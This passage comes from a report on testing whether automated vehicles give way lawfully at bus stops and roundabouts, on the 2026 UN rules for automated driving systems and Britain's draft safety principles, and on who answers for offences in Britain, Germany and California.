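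| Bus leaving a stop | The bus signals when the car is 70, 40 or 25 m behind at 50 km/h | Which of them goes first; braking by the car and by the driver behind it | It lets the bus out from 70 m and carries on from 25 m; at 40 m it may do either without emergency braking |

The 300 metres in the lane test is roughly the average distance that two lane changes took in light traffic, but it is far too short in dense traffic. The car will miss some turns, which is lawful. The tester should report missed turns separately, because counting them as violations would reward a car for forcing its way in.

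The braking limit could be the 1 metre per second squared from the German intersection formulas, but the results should also cover limits of 2 and 3. For roundabouts and bus stops, the limit should be the same in every run of a series so that developers cannot pass by adjusting it.

The three gaps at the roundabout come from the earlier example of a ring with traffic at 30 km/h. If the gap is above 6.0 seconds, the circulating driver doesn't have to slow down. If it is between about 4.8 and 6.0 seconds, the driver has to slow gently, which the treaty allows. The lower figure assumes that the driver reacts after one second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and keeps a normal following distance. Below that, the driver has to brake harder, so the automated car should wait.

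The UN rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal from April 2026 for guidance on those rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that normal interaction, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn, is acceptable even when others have to adjust their speed. The proposal is about disruption, not priority, but it supports a pass condition that allows some slowing by other traffic.

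In a simulator, the tester can rerun the scene with the car held behind the line to measure how much braking the car caused, as described earlier for designing rewards. A scene on a test track cannot be rerun exactly, so a remote-controlled target car can instead hold its speed until a safety limit triggers. The tester can then calculate from the recorded positions how hard a driver in the target car would have had to brake.

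In a priority test, the other cars shouldn't all run copies of the tested policy, because the copies may make way for a car that enters unlawfully and so hide the violation. *Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures the delay and instability that a driving policy causes in surrounding traffic, which a score for the tested car alone can miss. It runs every scene in two versions, one with the policy driving all the cars and one with it driving about 30 per cent of them. A priority test should include the mixed version, with other cars that do not give up their priority.

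### Changing one legal fact

Whether a car passes a test depends on local law. To check whether the car applies that law, a tester can run the same scene twice with one legally relevant fact changed. The car's behaviour should change accordingly.

| Scene | Fact to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn beside a cycle lane | Move the scene from Oregon to California | The car now merges into the cycle lane before turning |
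| Approach to a junction | Change a lane's arrow from left to straight on | The car no longer turns left from that lane, even if its map allows it |
| German roundabout | Remove the yield and roundabout signs | Right before left applies, and the car on the ring waits for entering cars |
| Swedish bus stop | Raise the speed limit from 50 to 60 km/h | The bus waits, and the car doesn't brake for it |
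| Bus stop in Oregon | Switch off the yield sign on the back of the bus | The car may pass |

The first pair of tests needs a cyclist approaching from behind. A drive that satisfies California's rule breaks Oregon's, so if a car passes both checks without changing its behaviour, one of the checkers is wrong. In the Oregon bus pair, a car fails only if it ignores the lit sign, because letting the bus out with the sign off is also lawful.

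The bus test should also include a school bus with its red lights on, because of the fault that led to Waymo's school-bus recall, and a case where hazard lights are on but those on one side are hidden. The roundabout test should include a circulating car that signals an exit and doesn't take it. The tester has to decide which responses are acceptable in each case before running the test, because it is too easy to excuse a failure after watching the video.

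China already organises its tests around traffic law. *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025) describes a method that China presented to a UN working group, in which testers check 12 driving tasks against 398 criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads. Simulation allows many runs, closed sites show whether real cars brake and steer as the simulator assumes, and public roads produce situations that nobody thought to simulate. According to the Chinese delegation, the method is already part of the country's pilot project for cars that drive themselves with a human ready to take over.

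### What the rules require before a car may drive

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also covers countries with different systems, such as the United States.

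The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require the system to comply with traffic law and to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to demonstrate this with a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Authorities then review the case.

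Neither set has a fixed pass mark. A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation contains no quantitative performance requirements. So a manufacturer has to show that its cars give way, but the rules don't specify how many conflicts it must test or how much braking the cars may cause. The manufacturer largely chooses the test design, including all the thresholds, subject to the authority's judgement.

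The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, member countries have six months, until late January 2027, to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The global regulation takes effect in a country only when that country brings it into its own law. NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in January in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A country that decides against adopting the global regulation must tell the UN why.

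The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026, and they remain in force. Germany's motor transport authority (KBA) can issue EU approvals for small production series, as it explains in *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

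In a draft of its application form, the European Commission (2021) asks for the member states and specific areas where the system "had been assessed to comply with local traffic rules". This is sensible because the duties vary so much from place to place. An assessment in Germany does not show that a system follows the Portuguese rule on roundabout lanes or the Swedish speed limit for buses.

### Britain's draft principles

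Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes Britain's self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government must publish safety principles to guide this assessment. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists ten draft principles, the first of which is that these vehicles should obey traffic law and follow the Highway Code.

The draft principle's mention of the Highway Code matters for all three duties, because much of the Code's guidance on them is only advice to human drivers. Under the principle, if a car never let a bus out, that would count against its manufacturer when the minister decides whether to authorise the car. But the principle uses "should", and the minister need only have "particular regard" to the principles, not refuse every car that breaks one.

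Principle 8 covers instructions from emergency services, the subject of one of Waymo's November recalls. Principle 10 requires any data from human drivers to come from comparable places and from British drivers who follow the rules. A driving policy trained on recordings of American drivers would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it because it expects British trials to be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. The sample-size calculation supports this for rare events like serious collisions. Small trials are a weaker reason for having no figures on giving way, because a tester can create 3,000 roundabout conflicts in a simulator whenever needed.

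The consultation also cites Waymo's research, which found that its vehicles had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States. This is strong evidence about crashes, but not about whether the vehicles give way when they should.

The UK government's consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The transport industry body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to a summary of a minister's letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

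### Who answers for the offence

Traffic offences are defined in terms of a driver, so if a driverless car cuts off a bus, the police have no one at the wheel to fine. Countries have dealt with this in different ways.

The British Act moves responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives to a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, which is usually the manufacturer or software developer. The Act protects the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The user-in-charge must still insure the car and take over when it issues a valid request. A licensed operator oversees trips that have no user-in-charge.

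If the car itself breaks a traffic rule, the regulator can issue compliance notices to the company and fine it. Likewise, the body that must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test is responsible for meeting the draft principles.

Most of this is still to come. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that no vehicle had been listed as automated even under the older Act of 2018. Until the new system is running, the person behind the wheel of a test car, including any of the robotaxis now in London, is still legally its driver.

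Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a person who switches on a system that drives but may signal for help still counts as the driver. The driver may look away from the road but has to take over when the system signals for help or when it obviously can no longer handle the driving.

A vehicle approved to drive without anyone at the wheel has no driver, so the Act divides the duties among others. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle can obey the traffic rules addressed to drivers. The owner has to maintain it and provide a technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve the manoeuvres that a stuck vehicle proposes. If the vehicle fails to give way, any of them may have breached their own duties, but none has committed the driver's offence. The owner is liable for injury or damage even without being at fault, as with any other car.

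California law treats whoever engages the automated system as the vehicle's operator, even if that person isn't in it. Police could make little use of this definition at the roadside, because an ordinary traffic ticket goes to a driver. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, allows an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer from July 2026. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's DMV. The notice itself carries no fine, but the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

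| Place | Who answers if nobody is at the wheel | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The authorised company, or the licensed operator for its part of the journey | Act passed; full framework expected by late 2027 |
| Germany | Manufacturer, owner and technical supervisor, each for their own duties | In force |
| California | The manufacturer, through notices to the DMV | In force since July 2026 |

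All three systems depend on someone noticing the violation. An officer can see a car run a red light, but a roundabout entry that makes another driver brake slightly too hard is over in seconds and rarely reported. A fleet that had to give way 10,000 times a day could still fail ten times a day after 3,000 clean test runs, because those runs don't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. The company's recordings may be the only evidence of most of these failures, so a regulator that wants to know how often the cars fail to give way has to ask for the recordings and run its own rule checker on them.
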